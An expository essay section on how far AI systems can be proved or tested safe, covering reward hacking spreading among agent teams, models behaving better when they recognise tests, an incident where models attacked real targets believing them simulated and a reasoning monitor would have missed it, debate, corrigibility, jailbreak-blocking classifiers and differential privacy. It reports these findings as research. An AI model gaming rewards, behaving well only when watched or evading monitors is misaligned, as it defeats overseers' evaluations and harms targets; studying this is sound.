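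Agents working in teams are an example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. If the teammate's cheat was accepted, 94% of them cheated, and 34% still did if an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. A developer who had tested only agents without such neighbours would have measured about 2%, and millions more tests would only have made that figure more precise. The failures were also not independent, since one cheat led to others.

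A model that recognises tests breaks the rule more thoroughly. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same mention barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites similar evidence from Anthropic's own audits. The model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the measured failure rates for the effect of awareness. In the worst case, a model that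 behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass three million tests and still have any failure rate in real use.

Developers can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of real tasks after the model has finished them. The sample then comes from real use, and the model can't predict which tasks somebody will check, so the 3/n rule applies again for as long as people keep using the model in the same way. But the developer learns the failure rate only after release, when the failures have already done harm, which is unacceptable if they are attacks on other companies.

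### Proofs about small transformers

A proof about the trained network could cover inputs nobody has tried. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues produced such proofs for very small transformers, the type of network used in language models, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 one-layer networks, each with about 8,300 parameters, to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks are right for 99.92% of inputs.

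There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can try them all. That is a valid proof, but each additional number in the list would multiply the work by more than 64. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs by working out how the networks find the answer. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to.

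This explanation lets one check cover many inputs. For example, in the list 5, 9, 30, 12, the network blends the contributions of all four numbers, but the last number, 12, has a special role because the network produces its output at that position. If the network outputs 30 for every list made from 30, 12 and 5, and for every list made from 30, 12 and 9, it must also output 30 for the original list. The proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs take the worst case for each part of the network separately, without checking which worst cases can occur together.

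| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Take the worst case for each part | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding the parts | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about a four-millionth as much work as the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five points lower. The shorter proofs lose far more accuracy because of small irregularities in the network that the researchers can't explain. A proof has to assume these irregularities combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's matrices one by one, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee vacuous.

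More layers would make this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how researchers could in principle build such a proof with a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. In that proof, each layer can multiply the error from the layer before, so if every layer doubles it, the error grows a billionfold over 30 layers.

VaultGemma is about 120,000 times as large as these networks, and nobody has a specification for its answers as exact as "name the largest number". The guarantee also covers only average accuracy over all lists. The 95.3% proof leaves nearly 800,000 lists on which the network might be wrong, and an attacker could choose one of them. Judging explanations of how a network works is a more realistic use for compact proofs than certifying a language model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats them this way, because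 a better explanation allows a shorter proof or a higher bound.

### Heuristic estimates in place of proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues, thinks proof is too strict a standard for large networks. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), its researchers Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed making estimates by assuming that quantities are independent until someone gives a reason to think they are related.

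Suppose a network's right answer scores 0.5 higher than the runner-up, and 100 unexplained errors can each change that lead by 0.01 in either direction. The errors could reduce the lead by as much as 1, so a worst-case proof can't rule out a mistake. But if the errors are independent, their total is usually around 0.1, and the chance that they erase the lead is about one in 3.5 million. A developer would need more than ten million trials to establish a rate that low by testing. ARC also hopes that this kind of analysis can detect when a model behaves well for a different reason than it did in training, which would help with models that recognise when they are being tested.

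The errors may not be independent, since training shaped them all together. An attacker would also look for inputs on which they all point the same way. ARC answers that anyone who discovers such a connection can add it to the calculation and correct the estimate. But nobody can know that they have found every connection, so a heuristic estimate isn't a formal guarantee.

In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested several ways to estimate how often small transformers produce very rare outputs. Methods based on the networks' internal activity did better than plain sampling, but searching for inputs that trigger the output did even better. The strongest argument for ARC's approach therefore remains the weakness of the alternatives, since worst-case proofs become vacuous and tests can't measure very rare failures.

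### Honesty, intent and corrigibility

Honesty has at least two possible definitions. A system might count as honest if everything it says is true, or if it says only what it believes. Checking whether statements are true requires a trusted source, which exists for dates in biographies but not for the questions people most need a very capable AI to answer. To check whether a system says only what it believes, we need a way to find out what it believes.

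Anthropic's investigation shows how hard it is to verify that a model reports its beliefs honestly. In July, Anthropic stated that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed, as they had written in their reasoning, that the targets were part of a simulation. By September it regretted making such a strong claim from the models' statements alone. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, it was much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Measurements of its internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. If Anthropic's researchers, with full access to the network,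 can't settle what a model believed in one incident, nobody can yet prove that a model always reports its beliefs honestly.

Intent is just as hard to prove, though researchers can test it. When they added clues to Opus 4.7's transcript that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. With Mythos 5, they added evidence that its surroundings were real, but this barely changed its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These are failure rates on particular inputs, so they don't guarantee how a model will behave on others.

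A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) proves that a robot whose goal is to help its owner will leave its off switch alone if the owner always decides correctly when to use it. Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of helping the owner by 10 units and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting at once has an expected benefit of 2. Letting the owner first decide whether to switch the robot off raises the expected benefit to 6, because the owner will block the action if it would do harm.

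The incentive to wait weakens if the owner makes mistakes. With these payoffs, the robot does better to wait only if the owner's error rate is lower than the probability the robot assigns to the action being wrong, here 40%. A robot that is 99% sure it is right would wait only for an owner who errs less than 1% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the robot's objective is to satisfy its owner's preferences, though it is uncertain what they are. This assumption is most of what people would like to prove about a trained language model.

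### Debate

Debate is a method for checking answers that a person couldn't check alone. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge.

Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, which the judge has no time to repeat. Each debater states the intermediate result at the halfway point. If these results differ, they look for the mistake in the first half, and otherwise in the second. They keep halving the remaining section in this way, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which is the only one the judge checks. Some of the steps can be matters of human judgement, such as whether a paragraph supports a claim.

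Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to describe the benefit of debate. A judge with limited time can check the answer to a problem in the class NP if somebody supplies a short proof. If two debaters both play as well as possible, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is much larger. PSPACE includes deciding who wins certain board games, where a written proof might have to list a reply to every possible sequence of moves.

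That theorem lets the honest debater use unlimited computation, which no real system has. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could exploit this by splitting a false claim into, say, 100 smaller claims, one of them false, without anyone being able to tell which. An honest debater who has to pick one to challenge will be wrong 99 times out of 100.

In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved a version of the debate result in which the honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against a far more powerful opponent. It applies to tasks that someone can lay out as a series of steps for people to judge. Their 2025 version also handles some arguments that are too complicated to check in full, as long as small changes in the probabilities assigned to the parts wouldn't change the conclusion.

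All of these results also depend on the judge. A judge who is right about 99% of steps may still not be good enough, because a dishonest debater can choose to disagree about a step the judge gets wrong. The theorems describe the best possible play, which training may not produce. They cover answers, not actions, so a model that always wins its debates honestly could still misuse a password.

### Impossibility theorems

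Some writers argue that nobody can ever prove an AI system safe, usually citing a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It implies that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever do harm. Suppose such a checker existed. To find out whether a program P ever stops, one could write a second program that runs P in a sealed environment and then does something harmful. The second program does harm only if P stops, so using the checker on it would reveal whether P stops. Alan Turing had already proved that no program can determine this for every P.

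The theorem is correct, but it applies to methods that must work for every program. Omohundro's gatekeeper can reject any program that comes without a proof. A language model with a fixed limit on the length of its input and output always stops, so a computer could in principle check all its answers by trying every prompt, as Gross and colleagues did for their small networks. If there are 100,000 possible tokens and each prompt has 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts to try. The obstacle is the amount of computation, which better proofs can reduce.

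Melo and colleagues accept much of this reply in *Machines That Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2025). They use Rice's theorem to show that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, then argue that developers should build systems that always stop, from operations already proved to be aligned. Building in the guarantee is sensible, but a system can do a lot of harm before it stops, and safe operations don't always combine safely. For example, reading a private file and sending an email can each be harmless, but doing one after the other can leak the file.

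Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that, under their definitions, no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI only if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

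The simplest version of the proof uses a program that asks the AI system whether the program itself always stops. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever, which makes the answer false. A safe system therefore can't answer yes, so the program stops. People who trust the system can prove this by the same reasoning, but the system itself can never say that the program stops. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, finding routes through networks, and systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

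The proof shows that a safe and trusted system has to abstain on some problems that people can solve. But the problem in the proof refers to the system's own answer, and few users would need it solved. Under this definition of AGI, a system that could do everything else a person can do would still not qualify because of that one problem. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions may be enough in practice. Their theorem rules out a system that is safe, trusted and meets the strict definition of AGI, but it gives no reason to expect that safety would greatly reduce capability on ordinary tasks.

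### Possible guarantees and their prices

The table runs roughly from the easiest properties to the hardest.

| Property | Possible guarantee | Main assumption | Likely price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | No connection leads from the model to the internet | The live settings match the checked ones, and the software enforces them | No online work |
| Permissions | The agent can't read or change forbidden data | Somebody chose the right permissions | Work on the rules, and some blocked tasks |
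| Off switch | Every process stops within a set time of a signal | No copy runs elsewhere, and somebody sends the signal | Interrupted work |
| Low failure rate | At most 3/n at 95% confidence, after n trials without a failure | Real use resembles the tests, and judges notice failures | Millions of trials for rare failures |
| Accuracy of a trained network | A proved minimum, so far only for tiny networks | An exact specification of the right answer | Years of research, and weak bounds |
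| Correct answers to hard questions | The honest debater wins if both play their best | The question breaks into steps that people judge correctly | Several model runs and human time for each question |
| Corrigibility | The system waits if people's errors are rarer than its own doubts | The system already wants what people want | Delays, and some good actions that people wrongly stop |
| Honesty about beliefs, and good intent | None known | | |

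## Why developers choose tested methods, and the arguments over paying for proof

Engineers can prove that a network is isolated or that a program never misuses its memory, yet most developers rely on tests for both. Better tools would remove some of their reasons. In other cases, they judge, often correctly, that a guarantee isn't worth what they would give up for it.

### What practitioners report

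Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed 216 professionals in Europe and North America about using proof and related methods for critical software. Many thought the methods useful and intended to use them more, but found them hard to use. The main obstacles were a lack of skills and education, and the difficulty of applying the methods to large systems. Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, surveyed 130 specialists, most of whom said engineers' lack of training was an obstacle.

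The specialists had already chosen formal methods for their own careers, so they know more about why proof is difficult than about why other developers never consider it. Some large companies do employ people with formal methods skills. *Formal Methods in Industry*, by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, has co-authors from Amazon Web Services, which has its own automated reasoning group, and from ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips.

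The best evidence on differential privacy comes from *Lessons Learned* (2022), for which Munilla Garrido, Liu and Matthes interviewed 24 privacy practitioners at nine major companies to find out why industry used the method so much less than academics wrote about it. Analysts had to go through long approval procedures to see sensitive data. Once they had access, little except poorly enforced rules stopped them from misusing it. A tool that answered queries immediately with differential privacy could therefore let these analysts do more, just as information-flow rules let some agents act without waiting for a person's approval. Munilla Garrido and colleagues thought a few improvements to the tools would make wide use achievable.

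Two years later, three Google researchers still found little everyday use. In *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024) blame a problem that better tools can't solve. Before a company can apply the definition, it has to decide how much one person may contribute, how to add up the privacy loss over time, and what counts as one record. The definition was supposed to settle these messy questions. Suppose a supermarket publishes weekly sales figures with an epsilon of 0.1 for each customer's shopping that week. That guarantee is very strong for a single week, but over ten years a regular customer's total epsilon reaches 52, which is too high to guarantee anything meaningful. The supermarket can't work out from the mathematics which of the two figures it should care about.

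### Why proof is still uncommon

A shortage of people who can write proofs explains much of why software developers rely on testing. When AI agents began to do this work in 2026, proofs soon covered 123 open-source libraries and the core cryptography of Signal. The shortage explains less about differential privacy, because anyone can download free programs that add the noise correctly. The larger obstacles there are the loss of accuracy and the questions Amin and colleagues describe.

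People also notice lost capability more easily than prevented harm. Users will complain within days if a protected agent fails seven more tasks in every hundred, but nobody will know about a theft it prevented. A manager who judges the agent by complaints will therefore undervalue the guarantee, even when it is worth the lost capability.

Competition strengthens the preference for tested methods. A customer can compare two agents on a benchmark in an afternoon, but would need an expert to judge whether the policies behind a proof are good. ARIA changed its plan partly because it no longer expected developers to agree to use gatekeepers in time.

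Finally, a tested method may simply be good enough.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The strongest example of a tested method is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that monitor a conversation and block dangerous answers, such as instructions for making weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question.

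*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presented a two-stage system that needs much less computation. A linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, checks every exchange as the model writes. Exchanges that look suspicious go to a second classifier, made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system refuses 0.05% of real queries and adds 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation did. If the previous generation still added about 24%, the new one adds less than 1%.

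People hired to attack the system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

Erase-and-check, the certified filter for language models, reduces usefulness much more. With Llama 2 it wrongly blocked 3% of safe prompts, and its guarantee doesn't cover reworded or encoded requests, which Anthropic's attackers were free to try. A developer is right to choose the classifiers over this guarantee.

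The classifiers' record still doesn't establish an upper limit on the risk. The 198,000 attempts came from particular people using the ideas they had at the time, and someone who wants to build a weapon needs only one method that works. But no available proof would establish that limit either.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

Developers sometimes give up capability for safety without getting a proof in return. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download and run. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material.

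The released model still programs well. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. We would need the Terminal-Bench score of the version trained with the removed material to know whether the removal made the model worse at ordinary programming.

The benefit to the public is probably small. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3% of the hacking tasks, so the new one is far more dangerous despite the cuts. A criminal could download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test, or train Kimi further on the missing material. Even so, Moonshot knowingly released a weaker model than it could have, which is evidence against the idea that developers avoid guarantees only because they refuse to give up any capability. Moonshot could also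 point to a lower hacking score as evidence of caution, whereas the benefit of a guarantee is usually harder to show.

### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau accepted a trade-off to get a formal guarantee because Title 13 of the US Code forbids it to disclose information about individual people. In the censuses of 1990, 2000 and 2010, the Bureau protected this information mainly by swapping the records of similar households in different places. It kept the rate and rules of swapping secret, so outsiders couldn't check how much protection the method gave.

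The Bureau then tested the published 2010 figures. It found that someone could identify more than 52 million people by linking reconstructed census records to commercial data, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). The Bureau therefore replaced swapping with differential privacy for 2020.

The new system, called TopDown, adds random noise to counts at every level from the whole country down to the census block, which is often a single city block. It then adjusts the results so that no count is negative and each state's blocks add up to its exact population count. The noise therefore had no effect on how many seats each state received in Congress. The guarantee for the redistricting data was weak because the Bureau set epsilon at about 17 for the data on people. In the worst case, someone who thought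 a fact about a person had a one-in-a-million chance of being true could become 97% sure of it.

*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) measured the loss of accuracy by comparing versions of the 2010 census protected by each method. The table gives the average error in a block's total population. The median inhabited block has 23 people.

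| Source of error | Average error (people) |
|---|---|
| Residents missed or wrongly counted | 5.5 |
| Data entry, wrong locations and similar mistakes | 1.5 |
| Swapping | 0 |
| TopDown, before adjustment | 39.1 |
| TopDown, as published | 4.9 |

TopDown thus added an error almost as large as the largest already in the census. Swapping left the totals intact because it exchanged households of the same size. But Kenny and colleagues found the two methods about equally accurate for counts of racial and ethnic groups. The errors also shrink quickly in larger areas. Cianfarani and Cohen (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data*, report an error of about 25% for urban blocks but only 0.31% for counties with fewer than 1,000 people.

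### Objections to the census noise

Alabama sued in 2021, arguing that it couldn't draw fair voting districts from deliberately altered data, but later dropped the case. Some academics shared the concern. Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, analysed trial data from the new system and concluded that the noise made it impossible to meet the equal-population rule for districts as courts then understood it.

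Cianfarani and Cohen tested this for state legislatures, where courts normally accept a district whose population is within about 5% of the ideal. They had a computer draw thousands of maps for each of 93 legislative chambers, using 2010 data protected by the new system, and then checked the maps against the data protected by swapping. In half of the chambers, at least 40% of the maps that had seemed to satisfy the limit broke it.

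A simple solution was to have the computer aim for 4.5% instead of 5%. In more than half of the chambers, no map then broke the limit, and at 4% this was true of 90% of them. Mapmakers could therefore still draw legal maps, though the noise left them a little less freedom. This solution doesn't work for seats in Congress, because many states balance those districts to within a single person. It also doesn't address voting rights cases, where lawyers try to draw as many districts with a Black majority as possible. For Georgia's lower house, 66% of the maps drawn that way had a different number of Black-majority districts in the other dataset.

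The census undercounts some groups by far more than the noise changes the count in any sizeable area. Cianfarani and Cohen cite estimates that the 2020 count missed 3.3% of Black residents and 5% of Hispanic residents. Courts have long accepted census figures despite such errors.

### The 2026 ban

The opponents eventually won through a government order rather than in court. In 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by President Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued over the system. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that judges ruled the suit came too late. On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) prohibited the Bureau from adding noise to any statistical product. The order makes coarsening the preferred method, which means rounding figures or combining them into larger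 groups, and allows the Bureau to withhold figures only as a last resort.

The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the order also bans swapping and synthetic data, so it doesn't restore the old method. Because Title 13 still applies, the Bureau will have to protect people by publishing less. John Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, told NPR that coarsening was guaranteed to reduce detail drastically. Small places will lose the most detail. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026) notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 people.

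Coarsening can also be less accurate than adding noise. Rounding a single count to the nearest ten gives a typical error of 2.9 people, while Laplace noise with an epsilon of 1 gives 1.4. This comparison somewhat favors noise, because a census has to divide its privacy budget among billions of published figures. Rounding can also reveal information about a person with certainty. If an attacker knows that 14 people are in a group and wonders about a fifteenth, a published figure of 10 means that the fifteenth person isn't in it, and a figure of 20 means that the group includes someone besides the 14.

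It isn't clear how much the Bureau will stop publishing. Its leaders answered questions at a conference on 2 August. According to audience notes cited in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, they confirmed that entire datasets would disappear. But *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports from the same meeting that the Bureau isn't discontinuing any data products. The Bureau plans to release a trial dataset for the 2030 census in mid-2027, and a new administration could revoke the order before the count. *Counted* (Hardy, 2026) reports that in October the White House budget office was still reviewing other major changes to the 2030 census.

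The dispute shows that a guarantee is harder to defend politically when its errors are easier to see than its benefits. Anyone could see that a block's population was wrong, but nobody could identify a person the noise had protected. An earlier, secret method had caused much less controversy for 30 years, although its errors in the racial data were of similar size.

### When a guarantee is worth its price

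Let p₀ be the probability of failure without the guarantee, p₁ the probability with it, L the loss from a failure and C the price of the guarantee. On average, the guarantee is worth paying for when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

An agent like CaMeL completes seven fewer tasks in every hundred than an undefended one. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers target one task in 1,000, that one attack in ten would succeed against the alternative, and that the guarantee stops them all. Over 1,000 tasks, the guarantee would then prevent 0.1 breaches on average, but the agent would complete 70 fewer tasks. The guarantee is therefore worthwhile if a breach does more harm than losing 70/0.1 = 700 completed tasks.

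The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows how much harm a breach must do, measured in completed tasks, for the guarantee to break even at a loss of 7 points and at a loss of 30 points. FIDES lost about 30 points with GPT-4o.

| Tasks attacked | Attacks that succeed | 7-point loss | 30-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 70 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 700 | 3,000 |
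| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 14,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 70,000 | 300,000 |

If a completed task saves ten minutes of somebody's time, worth $5, then 700 tasks are worth $3,500 and 14,000 are worth $70,000. An attacker who controls a company's payments could easily take more than either sum, while one who can only change the agent's restaurant recommendations couldn't. A full calculation would also include the guarantee's extra computing cost. But a person can often finish a task that the protected agent fails, so the loss may be less than the task's full value.

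Who bears the loss also matters. If the developer would pay a tenth of the cost of a breach and its customers the rest, the guarantee makes financial sense for the developer only above 7,000 tasks. Between 700 and 7,000 tasks, the developer saves money by leaving it out, although the developer and its customers together would be better off with it.

### Adaptive attackers and unknown failure rates

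Assuming a fixed success rate of one in ten is more realistic for accidents than for attacks. An attacker who fails can change the message and try again, and one who succeeds can use the same message on thousands of other people. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 63%. So p₀ tends to rise after release, while a guarantee that covers the attack keeps p₁ where it was. This is a strong argument for CaMeL, whose guarantee doesn't depend on the wording of the attack, but a weak one for certified image classifiers, because an attacker can use a sticker that the certificate doesn't cover.

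Uncertainty about the failure rate strengthens the case more than people might expect. Suppose a developer thinks it 90% likely that attacks succeed 0.1% of the time, and 10% likely that someone will find a method that works half the time. Using the most likely rate, the break-even cost is 70,000 tasks. But the rule requires the average rate, which is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%

This lowers the break-even point to about 1,400 tasks. Nearly all the expected harm comes from the unlikely case. Developers have good reason to take that case seriously, since adaptive attackers have broken many defences that passed their original tests.

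Irreversible harm calls for even more caution. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment, but nobody can make published medical records private again. If a single breach would bankrupt a company, the company can't rely on good years to offset the damage. It should be willing to spend more on prevention than the expected loss, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to lose without it.

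Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for provable safety applies this reasoning to what could be the worst loss of all, losing control of very powerful AI. If L is large enough, even a tiny reduction in risk justifies almost any sacrifice. But the same reasoning would justify every other measure with a tiny chance of helping, and nobody has the resources for them all. Supporters of a particular guarantee therefore have to show that it reduces the risk by more than the same effort would elsewhere.

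### Wrong specifications and false confidence

A guarantee with a wrong specification reduces risk by less than its users expect. If badly chosen policies let through a fifth of the attacks that would have succeeded, the break-even loss in the main example rises modestly, from 700 to 875 tasks. The problem is much worse when the specification leaves out the main danger, because p₁ is then almost the same as p₀ and no loss is large enough to justify giving up much capability.

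False confidence can make a guarantee harmful even when the theorem is correct. Suppose that, if users didn't check, 5% of attacks would succeed by sending data to a stranger, which the guarantee prevents, and another 5% by giving the user a false summary, which it doesn't. If careful users catch 80% of both kinds, 2% of attacks do harm without the guarantee and 1% do harm with it. But if users hear that the agent is "provably secure" and stop checking, the share that does harm rises to 5%.

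These figures are invented, but the mistake is easy to make when companies advertise a guarantee without its limits. Tested systems can also cause false confidence, as Clio's auditor did when it gave its best rating to descriptions that revealed an illness. Developers can reduce this danger by stating what a guarantee leaves out as prominently as what it covers.

### Users who move to a less safe rival

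A guarantee also does little good if people leave for a system without one. Suppose attacks on a developer's tested agent succeed 10% of the time, and attacks on a careless rival's agent succeed 30% of the time. If the developer adds a guarantee that stops all attacks but makes the agent less capable, some users will switch to the rival. If more than a third of the developer's users switch, attacks will succeed more often overall than they did before the guarantee.

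Moonshot's removal of hacking material has the same weakness, since the people it was meant to stop are the most likely to switch to DeepSeek. But customers with a lot to lose, such as a hospital responsible for its patients' records, might prefer the agent with the guarantee and might pay extra for it. The argument about rivals is therefore strongest for free consumer products, where users can switch quickly and seldom think about attacks.

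### Spending the money on testing

The objection about wasted money is often correct early in a project. New systems have many common faults, and a few days of testing will expose them at little cost. Testing can also reveal problems that nobody thought to specify. Tested methods can improve quickly, too. With Constitutional Classifiers, refusals and computing costs both fell greatly within about a year.

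Testing becomes less efficient as failures become rarer, because showing that a failure is ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials. A proof takes the same effort however rare the failure is. It can also find defects that use doesn't reveal, as seL4's proof did for many that early use of the kernel had missed. A sensible developer would therefore test first, then use proof where the remaining failures are rare, serious and easy to specify. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, proof will make sense for more software, but AI won't help with properties that nobody can specify.

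### Mixed designs

Developers can protect different parts of a system with different methods. The engineers who rebuilt Boeing's helicopter used a verified kernel to keep its software compartments separate and left most of the other code unverified. An AI company could do something similar with two agents. One would have a formal guarantee and handle payments and confidential files. The other would have no access to either and would rely on training and filters.

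If one task in ten needs the protected agent, and that agent still fails seven more tasks in every hundred than the unprotected one, the loss over all tasks falls from 7 percentage points to 0.7. If this still prevents 0.1 breaches per 1,000 tasks, protection breaks even when one breach does as much harm as 70 failed tasks, down from 700. The system has to choose the agent from the user's request alone, because otherwise a malicious email could get the unprotected agent to handle a payment. Users would also lose the convenience of having one agent that can read the web and pay for what it finds.

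The dispute over Clio suggests a similar division. A company could publish noisy counts of what people use its chatbot for, with a strong privacy guarantee and hardly any loss of accuracy, and keep the more revealing written descriptions internal.

### Making every competitor pay

If the law requires every developer to provide a guarantee, none of them loses customers by doing so. Aviation works roughly this way, since every manufacturer has to satisfy the same regulators, and aircraft engineers accept slower code to make certification easier. A legal requirement also helps when outsiders bear most of the loss, as did the companies whose systems Claude models broke into during tests.

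Lawmakers would have to write the requirement carefully, because a law that merely required differential privacy would permit an epsilon of 25. A better law would limit how far an attacker's suspicion may rise and let companies work out epsilon from that limit. There is also a risk in naming a goal without a method. Title 13 requires confidentiality for the census but doesn't say how to achieve it, so the same department could adopt a formal guarantee and later ban it without any change to the statute. National laws would also do little to control a model that anyone can download from abroad.

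Lawmakers could instead rely on liability, which doesn't require them to choose a method. If developers had to pay the full cost of every breach, the range between 700 and 7,000 tasks would disappear, and each developer could decide whether proof or testing was the cheaper way to avoid the loss. Liability works badly for harms that are too large for the developer to pay for or too hard to trace. Requiring proof in advance makes more sense for those harms, provided that the property is easy to specify and the proof is cheap. Proving that a test environment is cut off from the internet before a model practises hacking in it meets both conditions.
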